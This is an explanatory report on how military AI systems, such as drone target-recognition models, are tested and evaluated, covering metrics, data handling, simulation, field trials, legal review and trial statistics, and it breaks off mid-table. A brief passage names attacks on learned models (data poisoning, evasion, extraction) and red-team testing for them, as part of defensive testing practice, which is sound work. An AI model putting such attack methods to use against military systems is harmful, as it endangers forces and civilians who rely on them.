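# Test and evaluation standards for military AI and international cooperation on them

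## What are test and evaluation, and which military AI do they cover?

Test and evaluation means finding out whether a military system does what it should in the conditions where troops will use it. Armed forces test rifles, radars and aircraft before issuing them and while they are in service. They now also test artificial intelligence, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video, proposes targets to a headquarters, steers a boat or drafts an intelligence summary. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, describes the work as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. The purpose is to understand and improve systems and to assure that they are safe and fit for use.

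### Testing, evaluating and deciding

Testing generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation judges that data against stated criteria (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). If a drone's camera software finds 930 of 1,000 trucks on a range, that is a test result. Deciding whether 930 is enough is evaluation, and it requires a written definition of "enough".

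Testing and evaluation do not settle whether troops get a system. Richard and colleagues treat that decision separately because a different authority, typically outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluation alongside military need, cost and schedule. That authority may sensibly field a jammer that failed half its trials if the force is under attack and has no other jammer. It may also reject a system in peacetime because it costs too much, even if it passed every test. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a weapon's test results from seeing it in service.

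Most international texts use a longer term, TEVV, which stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that it serves its intended use. Software that meets a specification for recognising tanks in the desert passes verification, but it may still be useless to a brigade in a Finnish forest. The word "validation" causes confusion with AI because machine-learning engineers also use it for a step in training. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's rulebook for operational tests of AI, applies the term "validation dataset" to data that developers use to tune a model while building it.

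Tests also differ by who runs them and when. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives the plainest account in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and government staff carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. The government alone carries out operational testing, to see whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full production. (The Americans have a third category, live-fire testing, for how well a system survives attack and how well it destroys targets.)

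The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines operational testing as testing a system representative of the one units will receive, with typical military users and in realistic combat conditions. Each military department has an independent agency for this testing, which reports directly to the head of the service rather than to the manager of the programme being tested. The instruction defines "operational effectiveness" as the degree to which the *unit equipped with the system* can carry out its missions. A recognition model with excellent scores can fail on that measure if analysts have learned to ignore its alerts.

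### The assurance case

Engineers build an assurance case to explain why a system should be trusted, which test results alone do not do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a claim about the system is true. In this framework, the top-level claim of every case is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use.

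Take an invented example, a model that marks military trucks in video from a patrol drone.

- Claim: by day, over open farmland and from below 3,000 metres, the model finds at least nine trucks in ten.
- Evidence: testers flew the drone over 1,000 trucks on a range, and the model found 930.
- Argument: the range resembles the farmland where the brigade will fly, the trucks include the enemy's types and his usual camouflage, and the brigade will get the same camera and the same version of the software.

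If it snows, the claim and the evidence from the 930 trucks stay the same, but there is no longer a reason to think the evidence supports the claim. The same happens if the supplier sends a new version of the model. The test article is the exact version that testers examined, and the operating envelope is the set of conditions for which a system has passed its tests and received approval. Richard and colleagues regard a weak argument as the main danger with the newest systems, because claims and evidence without a sound link between them look like assurance even though nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claims.

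### Why learned software is different

Some AI can be tested like any other software. For decades programmers wrote AI by hand, as explicit rules and search procedures, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the results "just software", to which ordinary software tests apply. Machine learning models are harder to test. Developers give a model many examples, and a training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are right. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no simple meaning. An engineer can learn from the code how the arithmetic works, but not which objects the model will identify as trucks. Knowing the training data isn't enough either, because according to the Department of Defense manual, several training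 runs on the same data can produce different models.

An aircraft's makers can state its limits in altitude, speed and weather, and within those limits its behaviour mostly changes smoothly. Physics lets engineers anticipate the exceptions, such as sudden changes near the speed of sound, so a modest number of test flights can show how the aircraft will behave in the conditions between those tested. The Department of Defense guidebook offers no such assurance for many learned models. A small change in the input can flip the output, the inputs that cause failures may be scattered through the middle of the range as well as at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where they are. A model may therefore perform well on average but very badly in the worst case, and testers usually have to check each separately.

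Developers also retrain learned software on new data, some models keep learning in use, and real-world conditions can come to differ from the training data even when the software stays the same. Kapusta and colleagues conclude that assurance has to depend on continued checks after deployment. Test organisations used to long development programmes now have to judge software that may change much faster. The UK Ministry of Defence expects that some software-heavy systems may need updates within minutes or hours, whereas GAO found that 79 major American weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability.

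Both hand-written code and learned models can have hidden faults, and both get updated. But a programmer can usually trace a fault in hand-written code to particular lines and work out what a repair will affect, which is seldom possible with a learned model.

### Four kinds of military AI

For the purposes of testing, the useful way to sort military AI is by what a test has to show.

Recognizing objects in sensor data is the simplest case. Each image has a right answer, so a test must measure how often the model finds the objects present and how often it reports objects that aren't there, across the weather, terrain and enemy deception it will face. The best-known models in service come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects of interest in drone video.

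Decision support is software that gathers information and proposes options to people. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the same project, puts detections and other data on a shared map and helps staffs select targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A test of decision support must show that people decide better with the system than without it, which accuracy scores for the software alone cannot show. The test therefore has to include the people and check whether they notice a bad recommendation and still have time to reject it.

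Autonomous vehicles and weapons act without waiting for a person at each step, so a test must show that they do the right thing over a whole mission and that they stop or ask for orders when they should. Autonomy and AI are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. The Department of Defense guidebook treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of carrying it out. The Phalanx gun on American warships could detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself long before machine learning became popular. Newer systems do rely on learned models. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions reports of basic autonomy in the guidance of Ukrainian drones. Auterion's Skynode S, for example, is a small computer that can hold a drone on the target its operator chose after jamming has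 cut the radio link. Because the operator chooses the target, this does not meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it.

Language models and agents are the newest kind of military AI and the one with the most users. A language model produces text in response to a request, and an agent combines such a model with tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. The Pentagon's platform for both is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 and offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Harper quotes a senior official as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, and adds that staff had built 100,000 agents on it. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher count at almost the same time. By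 either count, more than half the department has used the platform.

It is hardest to define what a test must show for general-purpose models, because people use them for tasks their makers never trained them for. Testers have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does each one. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. Security is worth testing, but a secure model can still get a summary wrong. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual leaves out generative AI until procedures for it mature. Agents pose further problems because their memory and actions vary from one run to the next.

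Real systems mix these kinds. The Maven Smart System passes the output of recognition models to human planners. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon promised rigorous testing in its announcement. A recognition error in such a chain can reach a commander as a confident recommendation, which is a reason to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

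### Standards, policies, declarations and treaties

Rules about testing come in several legal forms, and public debate tends to run them together.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Engineers and officials, in a ministry or a standards body | Nobody by itself; a supplier, once a contract or law requires it | UK Defence Standard 03-050, on modelling and simulation |
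| National policy | One government | Its own forces and officials | US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons |
| Political declaration | Several governments | Nobody in law, though a breach may cost a government its reputation | The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy |
| Treaty | Governments, usually with ratification at home | The states that join, under international law | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions |

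Even within one government, some documents are more binding than others. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's test policies but not its guidance, because policies require a course of action and guidance is generally optional. Even an excellent guidebook on testing AI may therefore have no effect.

Legally binding rules also tend to be less technically detailed than voluntary standards. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. Lawyers may want test results for that review, but the article prescribes no test. A technical standard can specify a procedure down to the angle of a camera without obliging anyone to follow it. In an intermediate case, the UK Ministry of Defence aligns its list of simulation standards with a NATO equivalent so that allied systems can work together. This creates a common practice among allies without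 a new treaty.

Testing military AI raises two questions for states. The first is whether a state can show others that it tests well when the same results would reveal to an enemy where its weapons fail. Those who favour openness hope that it would lower the risk of accidental war, as advance notice of military exercises is meant to do. The second is whether states can make good testing common when they differ in their weapons, their law and sometimes what they mean by "validation". Answering one question does not settle the other, because allies could share a standard and keep every result secret, and a state could publish results from tests that no other state would accept.

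## How is a military AI system tested, step by step?

The US Department of Defense has published the most complete public account of how a military tests AI. It consists of the 2024 manual for operational testers, the AI guidebook for developmental testers, and a companion volume on machines that act by themselves, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Only the manual is binding, and the three documents do not show how closely programmes follow them.

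This section uses the truck-spotting model from the assurance case above as its example, but with a harder task. A brigade flies a small drone with a camera. Software on board finds vehicles in the video and sorts them into tanks, air-defence vehicles, military trucks and civilian vehicles. An analyst on the ground sees each detection on a map and decides whether to report it. The drone and its numbers are invented, but the type of system is real. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) covers automatic target recognition among the Pentagon's uses of AI.

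A programme first reaches the steps below in roughly this order. It then repeats many of them, because developers go back to their data after a bad field trial.

### Requirements

The brigade's need might be "tell us what is coming down the valley in time to do something about it". Nobody can test a need stated that way, so the army's requirements staff have to turn it into numbers and conditions. They might require the system to find nine in ten military vehicles from up to 3,000 metres, by day and night, with at most two false alarms per flight hour, and to show each detection to the analyst within ten seconds.

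Testers should read the draft before anyone approves it. They have always checked that a requirement is testable in principle, and the Department of Defense now also wants them to check that a programme could afford the tests, because learned models need so many. The approved requirement then feeds the test and evaluation master plan, which the programme manager's test team writes. The plan sets out the measures, the data, the simulations and the trials. Its scope depends on an assessment of the risk to the mission, so a drone that only watches should need less testing than one with a warhead. (The approval process itself has just changed. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the one that the AI guidebook describes in January 2026.)

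Requirements often fail because they reward the wrong thing. The AI guidebook describes a chemical-attack detector whose maker is paid for catching attacks. The maker therefore penalises missed attacks heavily in training, which raises false alarms and may leave soldiers with a detector they can't use. A drone contractor paid only for finding tanks has the same incentive to accept false alarms.

Requirements for autonomous behaviour are even harder to write. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers specifying a robot arm that avoids objects while picking up a tool. If they write that the arm shall not contact objects and shall grasp the tool, the requirements contradict each other, because the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid, the list is never complete, and if they leave out the detail, the designer doesn't know what to build. Requiring a system to be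 "as good as a human analyst" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the best analyst or the average one, and it could refer to average results or to the worst mistakes.

### Data

Developers need thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, and testers need pictures that the developers have not used. The Department of Defense divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the training set and tune it on the validation set. Developers and testers share the third, the test set, so that both measure the same thing when they check what the finished model can do. Developers never see the fourth, the independent test set. It shares no pictures with the other sets, and it includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs as well as ordinary ones. The programme manager appoints a trusted agent to help maintain the test data, and the operational test agency holds back the independent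 set until it runs its own tests.

Before training begins, developers and government testers verify that the data is correctly labelled, that the files are in order and that nobody has tampered with them. They also validate that the data suits the mission. Perfectly labelled footage of tanks still fails validation if it was all filmed in July and the brigade will fight in winter. The developers record the results in a data card, a short document that gives the source of the data, its original purpose, every change made to it and its known gaps.

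Data can go wrong in ways that a good test score conceals:

- **Near-copies.** Two frames from the same second of video are different pictures, so a careless team could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model then meets almost the same tank twice and scores too well.
- **Too many targets.** If nearly every training picture contains a tank, the model may report tanks in empty fields. Engineers call this "giraffing", after models that saw giraffes everywhere because their training pictures had so many.
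- **Artificial pictures.** Real footage of a rival's air-defence vehicles is scarce, so developers may generate some. The model can then learn some quirk of the generated pictures that real vehicles lack. Testers can compare the statistics of the two kinds of picture, but nobody knows beforehand which features the model will rely on.
- **No access.** If the contract didn't secure the training data for the government, its testers cannot check any of this.

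Testers also have to judge how much their pictures should differ from the training pictures. A test with very similar pictures doesn't show how the model handles new conditions, but if the pictures are too different, the model fails and nobody learns why. The Department of Defense describes ways to measure similarity as a current research topic. When it published the guidebook in February 2025, it had not yet issued official guidance on how programmes should meet its requirement to accredit their data.

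### The model alone

The developers and then government testers run the finished model on pictures that were not used to train it and compare its outputs with the right answers. Suppose the pictures show 1,000 military vehicles and 4,000 civilian ones.

| | Model reports a military vehicle | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 military vehicles | 930 | 70 |
| 4,000 civilian vehicles | 120 | 3,880 |

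The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

- **Recall** is the share of real military vehicles that the model found: 930 of 1,000, or 93%.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's reports that were right: 930 of 1,050, or 89%.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of civilian vehicles that the model reported as military: 120 of 4,000, or 3%. Troops often prefer to count false alarms per flight hour.
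- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that were right: 4,810 of 5,000, or 96%.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand but often the least useful. Software that never reported a military vehicle would be 80% accurate on these pictures. The AI guidebook gives a more extreme example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and worthless. Precision also depends on the mix of traffic and will fall where military vehicles are rarer.

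Recall and false alarms usually rise and fall together. The model gives each detection a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the analyst gets an alert. If they lower it, the system finds more tanks but raises more false alarms. Testers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, with the false alarm rate on one axis and recall on the other. The curve does not show which threshold to choose. Engineers like to combine precision and recall into a single figure, the F1 score, which treats the two as equally important, but commanders rarely see them that way. Missing an air-defence vehicle may lead to the loss of an aircraft, while a false alarm, if nobody fires on it, takes up only a few seconds of the analyst's time.

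Calibration is how closely the model's confidence scores match how often it is correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 detections it scores at 90% are correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by score and counting how many in each group were correct. If only 60 of those 100 were correct, the model is overconfident, and an analyst who trusts its scores will pass on far more mistakes than expected.

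Recall pooled across classes can hide the worst failure. Suppose the military vehicles include 900 trucks, of which the model finds 95%, and 100 air-defence vehicles, of which it finds 40%. Pooled recall is just under 90%, which looks almost good enough. Averaging the recall for each class gives less than 68%. A programme that reports only the pooled figure could field a drone that misses most of the vehicles that can shoot down aircraft.

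Testers then alter the pictures slightly, for instance by dimming or blurring them, to see whether the model's answers change. The developers sum up the results in a model card, which states what the model is for, how it performed in various conditions and where it is weak. When the government has no right to examine the model separately from the product, its testers have to look for the typical failures of learned models in the behaviour of the whole system.

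### The assembled system

The model that did well in a laboratory now has to run on a small chip in a vibrating drone. Developers often compress a model to fit the chip, and the Department of Defense tells testers to consider how compression affects performance. The video may be grainier than the training pictures, and the radio link may delay it. The department mentions a dirty camera lens as an example of a small change that can disrupt a learned model.

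Errors also accumulate from one component to the next. If one model finds 93% of the vehicles and a second model puts 90% of those in the right class, the system correctly identifies only 84% of the vehicles. If the drone then misjudges its own position, some of those will appear in the wrong field on the map. Developmental testers and the contractor's engineers should therefore add one component at a time and test after each. If a team connects everything at once and the system performs badly, finding the cause may take weeks. The test reports from this step go into the assurance case.

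Some hazards come from the way parts work together, even when every part does what its designers intended. Engineers look for these with a method called system-theoretic process analysis. They list the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and ask what would happen if each command came too early or too late, lasted too long, or never came. The Department of Defense describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews and before the test flights. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For instance, the procedures sometimes left it unclear when control passed between the human and the software. The results depend heavily on who applies the method, and it doesn't give probabilities, but the case is a good argument for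 doing more than the mandatory checks.

### Simulation

Simulation lets testers place a rival's air-defence vehicles in any terrain and weather, thousands of times, which no army could do with real ones. Ideally, testers feed simulated video to the exact software that will run on the aircraft, because an imitation of the software may not have the same faults. The Department of Defense also prefers simulations that the government owns, since a contractor's simulator may be biased in favour of the contractor's own product.

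The simulation needs testing as well. In American practice, engineers verify that it works as designed, validate it against the real world, and then ask a designated authority to accredit it for a particular use. To validate it, the team flies the drone over real vehicles, reproduces the same flights in the simulator, and compares the results, including how much they vary. Suppose the system finds, on average, 90% of vehicles in the real flights and 91% in the simulated ones, but the real flights range from 70% to 98% and the simulated ones only from 88% to 94%. The averages are close, but the simulator leaves out whatever made the system perform poorly on some of the real flights.

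The difference between simulated and real behaviour, which engineers call the reality gap, is a particular problem for learned models. A model may react to a detail of simulated foliage that no human would notice, or the simulator may leave out a detail that matters. According to the Department of Defense, a simulation already approved for ordinary weapons will probably need new approval to test AI.

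A deeper weakness is that real flights cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. The guidebook acknowledges that no method can validate a simulation where there are no live data and behaviour may change abruptly. Testers most want a simulation for those conditions. The accreditation report should therefore state which conditions the comparison flights covered, so that nobody treats a result from outside them as equally reliable.

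### Choosing the test conditions

Real flights are expensive, so testers use a branch of statistics called design of experiments to choose which ones to run. They start by listing the factors that might affect the result and choosing a few settings for each.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow |
| Ground | Farmland, forest edge, village |
| Height of drone | 1,000 m, 2,000 m, 3,000 m |
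| Concealment | None, mud and branches, camouflage net |
| Movement of vehicles | Parked, slow, fast |

Testing every combination of six factors with three settings each would take 729 flights, or about a year at two flights a day. A standard statistical plan needs only 18 flights. Each setting appears in six of them, and each pair of settings from different factors, such as snow and dusk, appears in two.

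This balance lets an analyst separate the effects of snow and light. The six snow flights include two by day, two at dusk and two at night, and so do the six clear flights. If the system does worse in snow, the light cannot be the reason. A team that flew whenever convenient might have done all its snow flights at dusk, and then it could not tell whether snow or dusk caused the problem.

Testers can't control when it snows, so they fly the snow flights when it does and randomise what they can, such as the order in which they test the heights. They also work in rounds. If height hardly seems to matter in the first 18 flights, they can hold it fixed in the next round and concentrate on camouflage nets in bad weather. The result is a test matrix, a table of every flight and its conditions. The operational testers include it in their test plan, along with the analysis they intend to do.

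The method assumes that performance changes fairly smoothly between the conditions tested. The Department of Defense warns that this assumption tends to make learned models look more predictable than they are. Eighteen flights also cover at most 18 of the 27 combinations of any three factors, so they may miss a failure that occurs only for netted vehicles in snow at dusk. To find worst cases, the guidebook recommends a second kind of test, in which testers or automated tools look for failures and use each result to choose the next trial. The automated tools need an accredited simulation, so the quality of their results depends on the quality of the simulator.

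### Field trials with ordinary operators

The independent operational test agency now takes over. It first holds a readiness review to check that the system works well enough to justify using a range and a few hundred soldiers. Then it gives the drone to ordinary soldiers with ordinary training and hides real vehicles from them. Evaluators measure how often the system does its job, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds and how much work it creates for the crew. They also check whether the brigade learned about the vehicles in time, which was the original need.

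The Department of Defense warns against testing with "golden" crews, hand-picked or trained by the contractor, who get results that a normal unit cannot. It also recommends leaving time for free play, in which both sides do as they like, because scripted trials rarely bring out unexpected behaviour.

A trial can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, a model that seems to recognise tanks may be detecting the churned mud around them, which may be absent on the next battlefield. Testers therefore need recordings of what the software detected and when, as well as the outcome. Another common problem is that developers improve the model halfway through the trial. The Department of Defense requires the test plan to state when and how often developers retrain the model, including during the test. Without that record, an evaluator could average results from two different versions of the system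 as if they were one.

The agency writes a test report, which most outsiders never see. The public gets summaries of some programmes in yearly volumes such as the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

### Jamming, deception and cyberattack

An enemy will try to make the drone fail, so testers jam its radio link and satellite navigation to see whether the analyst notices that the picture has frozen or that the map positions have drifted. They also put out decoys and camouflage, and they record what the drone does when it loses all contact, such as returning, circling or carrying on.

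Learned models give attackers targets that older systems lack, and the Department of Defense requires testers to cover four kinds of attack on them. Data poisoning means tampering with the model's training data. Evasion means deceiving the finished model, for example with a misleading pattern on a vehicle. Interrogation and extraction mean querying the system to learn how it behaves or to recover sensitive information from it. Much of this testing can start long before the field trials. In February 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, issued a separate manual for the early part of the work, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

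Red teams, which play the enemy, do much of this work, and their findings go into the operational and live-fire reports. Their results depend on how well they understand the enemy, and the Department of Defense lists mistaken assumptions about the adversary among the method's main limits. If a red team uses last year's decoys, for example, its tests don't show how the system copes with newer ones. Testers also need to combine attacks with ordinary difficulties, because an analyst who spots a decoy on a quiet afternoon may miss it at night when the video stutters.

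### How far operators rely on the system

The analyst is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, and one who accepts every report only adds delay. Testers can measure how many mistakes the analyst catches. Of the 1,050 reports in the table above, 930 were right and 120 were false alarms. If the analyst accepts 900 of the correct reports and 60 of the false ones, precision rises from 89% to 94%. The review has removed half the false alarms, but it has also rejected 30 real vehicles.

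People often trust a machine too much or too little. Some see it succeed and come to accept whatever it produces, which psychologists call automation bias. Others see it make one silly mistake and ignore it from then on, which is algorithm aversion. The Department of Defense calls an operator's trust well calibrated when their reliance on the system matches its performance. A good analyst would rely on the drone over open farmland by day and be suspicious of it over a snowy village at dusk. Testers can check this by inserting known errors into the feed in both settings and recording which ones the analyst rejects.

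The Department of Defense also asks whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its normal limits, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The master plan must include a strategy for answering these questions. Testers should observe operators rather than rely on questionnaires, because people are poor judges of their own attention. Tests should also include operators who are tired, overloaded or bored. Boredom is hard to reproduce in a test, because an analyst who knows that evaluators have planted errors will look for them more actively than during a long, uneventful night shift. According to the guidebook, measures of how well people and machines work as a team are still incomplete.

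### Legal review

Additional Protocol I requires legal review of new weapons and prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States differ on whether a drone used only for surveillance needs a review. The need is much clearer if the brigade connects the drone to a munition that strikes whatever the software labels a tank.

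The lawyers then need many of the results from the earlier steps, in more detail than a commander would want.

- **Distinguishing targets.** A 3% false alarm rate means that the model took 120 of 4,000 civilian vehicles for military ones. A lawyer has to know which ones. If they were mostly tractors at extreme range in rain, a restriction on range and weather may deal with the problem. If they were ambulances at close range, it probably won't.
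- **Limiting effects.** The lawyer needs to know how accurately the munition hits, how large an area it affects, how long it keeps searching, and whether it stops when it loses contact or an operator calls it off. These answers come from the field trials and the jamming tests.
- **Human control.** If the legal argument depends on an operator who checks every target, the reliance tests show whether operators really do.

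US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 adds two policy reviews by senior officials for autonomous weapons. In the first, before formal development, reviewers must verify that the test plans are adequate and that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They must also verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time the commander intended or, if it cannot, ask for further orders or break off. In the second, before fielding, reviewers check that the tests were adequate and complete.

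Tests alone can't settle the legal question, because no treaty sets an acceptable error rate and the lawfulness of a particular attack also depends on what the commander knows and expects at the time. But without test results, a lawyer has only the manufacturer's description to go on. The written legal opinion should name the version tested and the conditions covered, and commanders should treat those conditions as limits on use.

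Coordination between testers and lawyers often fails because they talk too late. If the lawyers first see the results when the programme is ready to buy, they may find that nobody counted ambulances separately. They could have asked for that while the testers were writing the plan, when it would have taken almost no extra work.

### Updates, new theatres and retirement

Another round of testing starts once the system is fielded. The programme manager has to plan for it, and the Department of Defense requires the plan to state what will trigger new tests. The test organisations help monitor the fielded system. If its performance drops, the system should be able to warn its users and return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

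Monitoring usually begins with the inputs. If the drone's pictures start to differ statistically from those used in development, which engineers call drift, performance may be about to fall, even if nobody has complained. The analysts' corrections also help. When an analyst rejects a false alarm, the rejection is recorded, but nothing is recorded when both the software and the analyst miss a tank. Units in the field can therefore track precision much more easily than recall, and a drop in recall may go unnoticed until troops encounter a tank that was missed.

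After an update, testers repeat the old tests, a practice called regression testing. A model retrained on snowy scenes may find more trucks in snow but fewer on farmland. Testers also need to repeat the search for worst cases, because average performance can improve even when the update introduces a serious new failure.

Moving a system to a new theatre requires more testing. If the brigade takes its drone from northern farmland to a desert coast, the software stays the same, but the ground, light, civilian traffic and enemy vehicles all change. The old results still apply to the battery and the radio, and perhaps to little else. The programme needs new pictures, a new independent test set, some new flights and a review of the legal opinion. A cautious commander would issue the drone to a few units first. Whether or not a system has moved, the Department of Defense recommends regular tests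 and red-team attacks after fielding, because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear earlier.

Shortages of money and staff are the usual obstacles to monitoring a system in service. Programmes for ordinary weapons can disband much of their test team once the weapon is in service, but the Department of Defense warns that AI programmes have to keep theirs. Otherwise, nobody will be there to carry out the monitoring plan.

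Eventually the drone gets a new camera, or the enemy gets new vehicles, and retraining no longer helps. The programme then withdraws the system. It should keep the test records so that the next team can see where such models tend to fail. The successor needs a new independent test set, because the developers learned a little about the contents of the old one each time testers reported a failure on it.

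## How many tests are enough, and what does a pass prove?

A programme can follow every step above and still run too few trials, or run thousands that prove little. Statisticians can calculate exactly how many trials are enough, but only under assumptions that field trials rarely meet.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose the brigade's drone flies a fixed number of missions and succeeds on all of them. If its reliability, R, is the chance that it succeeds on any one mission, its chance of succeeding on n missions in a row is Rⁿ. A drone with 90% reliability has a 35% chance of ten successes in a row, so ten successes are weak evidence that a drone is more than 90% reliable. Its chance of 29 in a row is just under 5%, so a tester who sees 29 successes and no failures can claim, with 95% confidence, that the reliability is at least 90%.

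To show reliability R with confidence C, the tester needs enough trials that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, this gives the middle column below. The last column is for a test that allows one failure.

| Reliability to show | Trials needed if none may fail | Trials needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
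| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Engineers rarely do this calculation by hand. The documentation for the Python package `reliability` works through the 99.9% case, gets the same 2,995, and warns that the tester can't claim the result if any trial fails. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

A 95% confidence level means that a drone with only 99% reliability would pass the 299-trial test about one time in twenty. Readers can easily mistake it for a 95% chance that the drone is good enough.

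A drone that exceeds the reliability requirement can still fail the test. With 99.5% reliability, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 missions. Even with 99.9% reliability, it passes only 74% of the time. If the test runs to 473 missions and allows one failure, the 99.9% drone passes 92% of the time, so a contractor with a good product may prefer the longer test.

The testers have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they plan 299 missions, see one failure and only then extend the test to 473, their confidence falls to about 92%. If the developers fix the fault after the failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier missions tested a different version of the drone.

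### Trials that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Ten flights over the same valley on the same afternoon don't meet that condition. If the low sun blinds the camera on the first flight, it will probably do so on the others.

Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and all 300 runs succeed. According to the table, that should show 99% reliability if the runs are independent. But suppose results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means the runs are unrelated and 1 means all ten always succeed or fail together. With independent runs, the variance of the number of successes in a scenario would be ten times the variance of a single run. Correlation adds half a run's variance for each of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of runs, which brings the total from 10 to 55 times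 the variance of a single run, a 5.5-fold increase.

The 300 runs are therefore worth about 300 / 5.5, or 55 independent runs, which support a reliability of roughly 95%. In general, the tester divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation. (This is an approximation, since the correction is for averages, but it is good enough for planning.)

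Repeating the same scenarios more often hardly helps. With 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, even a million runs of each would give no more information than 60 independent runs. Running 300 different scenarios once each would be far better, although they could still share something, such as a test range or the same few target vehicles.

Software that produces answers quickly makes this problem worse. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a trial called DASH 2, in which AI tools matched weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. If the correlation between solutions to the same problem were 0.5, each vendor's 6,000 solutions would be worth about 40 independent ones. The real correlation isn't public, but it may well have been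 high. Henley reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault was making at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

Someone also has to decide which of the 6,000 solutions were right. Breaking Defense (2025) noted in its coverage of the DASH trials that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

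### Trial counts from real programmes

The US Air Force has published some trial counts for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that its Test Pilot School uses to test AI pilots. In 2023, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and says the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same version.

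In September 2024, the same aircraft flew with a safety filter, software that takes over part of the control when a pilot's commands would carry the aircraft past a set limit. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that the filter passed all 14 test points in five flights. In the g-force test, the aircraft exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because it responds to commands with a slight delay, but they still counted the test as a success. This may be reasonable, but with so few trials the result depends heavily on such decisions, so testers should write down the pass criteria beforehand.

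In the HAVE HEAT trial in April 2026, an AI agent used an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A towards a live T-38 jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). This was progress, because a year earlier *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things missing from the aircraft's tests.

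The table applies the zero-failure formula to these three counts, generously assuming that nothing failed and that the software did not change. The last column treats each flight as a single trial, in case everything on one flight tends to succeed or fail together.

| Trial | Published count | Reliability shown at 95% confidence, every event independent | Reliability shown, one trial per flight |
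|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A AI programme, 2023 | 21 flights | 87% | 87% |
| X-62A safety filter, 2024 | 14 test points in 5 flights | 81% | 55% |
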